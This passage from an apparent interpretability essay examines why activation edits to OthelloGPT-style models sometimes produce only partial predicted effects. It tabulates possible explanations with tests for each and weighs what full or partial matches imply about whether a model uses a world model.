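When an edit produces only some of the implied predictions, the remaining errors can help to identify the cause.

| Explanation | Errors it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The edit wrote the state inaccurately | The output fits a slightly different state, and the errors change with the strength or direction of the edit | Run the simulator on the state that separate probes read after the edit |
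| The model gets the old state from the history by a second route | Old predictions survive, and the old value may return in later layers | Edit the earlier positions too, or stop later layers from reading them |
| The model uses piecemeal rules | Errors recur on particular patterns, whatever the rest of the state | Look for the same errors in real sequences that contain those patterns |
| The edit came after the model had computed dependent results | Probes read the new state, but the old predictions remain | Make the same edit in earlier layers |
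| The internal state is coarser than the simulator's | Edits to some variables never work, or the next prediction is right and later ones are wrong | Compare states that differ only in what can happen several steps later |
| The target state is ill defined | The output consistently fits another reasonable target | Score the output against every reasonable target |

Inaccurate writes are common. Ehrlich and colleagues found that the directions their probes used to read a belief were almost perpendicular to the directions that encoded it. Their edits worked only after they switched to the encoding directions. The simulator test can reveal when an edit has changed more than intended. Baldwin's edit to A1 also changed the probe's reading of B2, and the low probability of B4 was wrong for the intended board but correct for the board the probe read.

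A second route seems to exist in the adjacent game without flips, where inverse-map edits worked better when they were also applied at the position where the disc entered the move list. In standard Othello, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for a second copy of the board at the current position. The researchers removed the probe's directions after the sixth layer and trained a new probe, which was 33% accurate, compared with 99.4% before the removal. They conclude that the model has only one copy. However, guessing each square's most common contents is right 61.8% of the time in the data of Nanda and colleagues, so the new probe may have been poorly trained. The test also can't detect a nonlinear copy, or one at an earlier position.

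Old predictions can survive an edit because the edit came too late or because the old information reached the output by a second route. Blocking the later layers' access to earlier positions can distinguish these explanations. The old predictions should disappear if they came from those positions, but not if the model had already stored them at the current position. A late edit better explains the failures after layer 6 in standard Othello, because the remaining layers hardly use earlier positions.

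A researcher testing for piecemeal rules also needs to know how the model behaves without an edit. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the original Othello model's top prediction is legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of positions that follow a pass, which the move list doesn't mark. If an edited model makes a mistake that the unedited model also makes in real games with the same pattern, the edit did not cause the mistake.

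A coarser state probably explains the partial effects in the standard game without flips, where a disc's colour depends only on its square. It may also explain those in Rayworld, where the model seems to compute a picture of the next frame instead of positions. In both worlds, the training data give an independent reason to expect a coarser state.

A good edit can look bad if its target is ill-defined. For instance, a researcher might not specify whether D4 turns white before or after Black's move, or which lines of a program have already run.

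Several of these causes can act together. In the chess studies, for instance, a blurred reading of nearby pieces could combine with a rule that depends on a check symbol in the text.

### From a full match to "the model uses this world state"

Suppose edits of many kinds bring a model's predictions into full agreement with a simulator. The argument that the model uses the simulator's world state then has four premises:

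1. After edits to many variables, the predictions match the simulator's, including those that should stay the same.
2. The edit supplies only the state, and the later layers work out the predictions.
3. The later layers treat the edited activations as they treat activations from ordinary inputs.
4. No other internal variable would lead to the same predictions in these tests.

The conclusion is that the model uses this world state when it makes its predictions.

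A strong editor can make the second premise false by computing the answer itself. If a layer's activations already contain the next prediction, an inverse map learns to write that prediction too, even without being trained on predictions. The edits after the last layer, described earlier, test for this. They fail in Othello but work in Rayworld, so the second premise seems false for Rayworld. A single probe direction is much less able to encode an answer, especially when the correct predictions depend on the rest of the board.

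An edit could also violate the third premise by activating a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs. Brodjian and colleagues partly address this concern, since their Othello model kept predicting well when they overwrote the activations after layer 4 or 5 to represent the unchanged board. A useful second check would be to delete the board directions and measure how much worse the model predicts on ordinary inputs. Success on unreachable boards is weaker support for this premise, since no ordinary input leads to them.

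Vafa and colleagues' results challenge the fourth premise. A model that represented only which moves are legal might pass every next-move test if the editor could translate each board into its set of legal moves. This objection is more serious for inverse maps than for vector addition, which makes the same change on every board. How recolouring E6 affects the legal moves depends on the discs around it, so no fixed change to a list of legal moves could give the right answer in every position. If adding the same E6 direction works across many boards, the later layers must be combining the colour of E6 with information about other discs.

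Even if all four premises hold, a full match on legality does not show that a world model is causally complete in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because other information may still affect which legal moves the model prefers. It also does not show whether the model computes legality with one general procedure or with hundreds of local rules.

### From a partial match to "it has no world model"

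The opposite argument is shorter:

1. If the model had a world model, editing its state would produce all the implied predictions.
2. The edit produced only some of them.
3. Therefore the model has no world model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise holds only under further conditions. The edit must write the intended state, reach every copy that the later layers use and come before the model computes its answer. The target state must be well defined, and the model must predict correctly when an ordinary input leads to that state. A partial match therefore shows only that the model lacks a world model or that at least one of these conditions fails.

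Each explanation in the table predicts different errors and has its own test. Without these tests, the claim that the model has a world model would be impossible to refute, because its defenders could blame every failure on the edit. If an edit still fails after the tests have ruled out the alternatives, the failure is evidence against the variable in question.

In the standard game without flips, every kind of edit fails, and the training games explain why. It is reasonable to conclude that the model has no independent colour variable, but not that it has no world model. Its predictions are nearly perfect, so it must at least track which squares are occupied and whose turn it is.

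The first premise also assumes that a model either has a complete world model or has none. On Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's account, a network can combine a world model with other heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. The critic may reply that this standard is too weak, since almost any result above chance would then count as a partial world model. A claim of a partial world model becomes testable when researchers specify which variables the model uses, for which predictions and in which positions. For the late Othello games, they could claim that disc colours determine the legal moves the model finally predicts, even when a shortcut finds those moves first. That claim would fail if editing the disc colours after the shortcut had produced its answer left the predicted moves unchanged.
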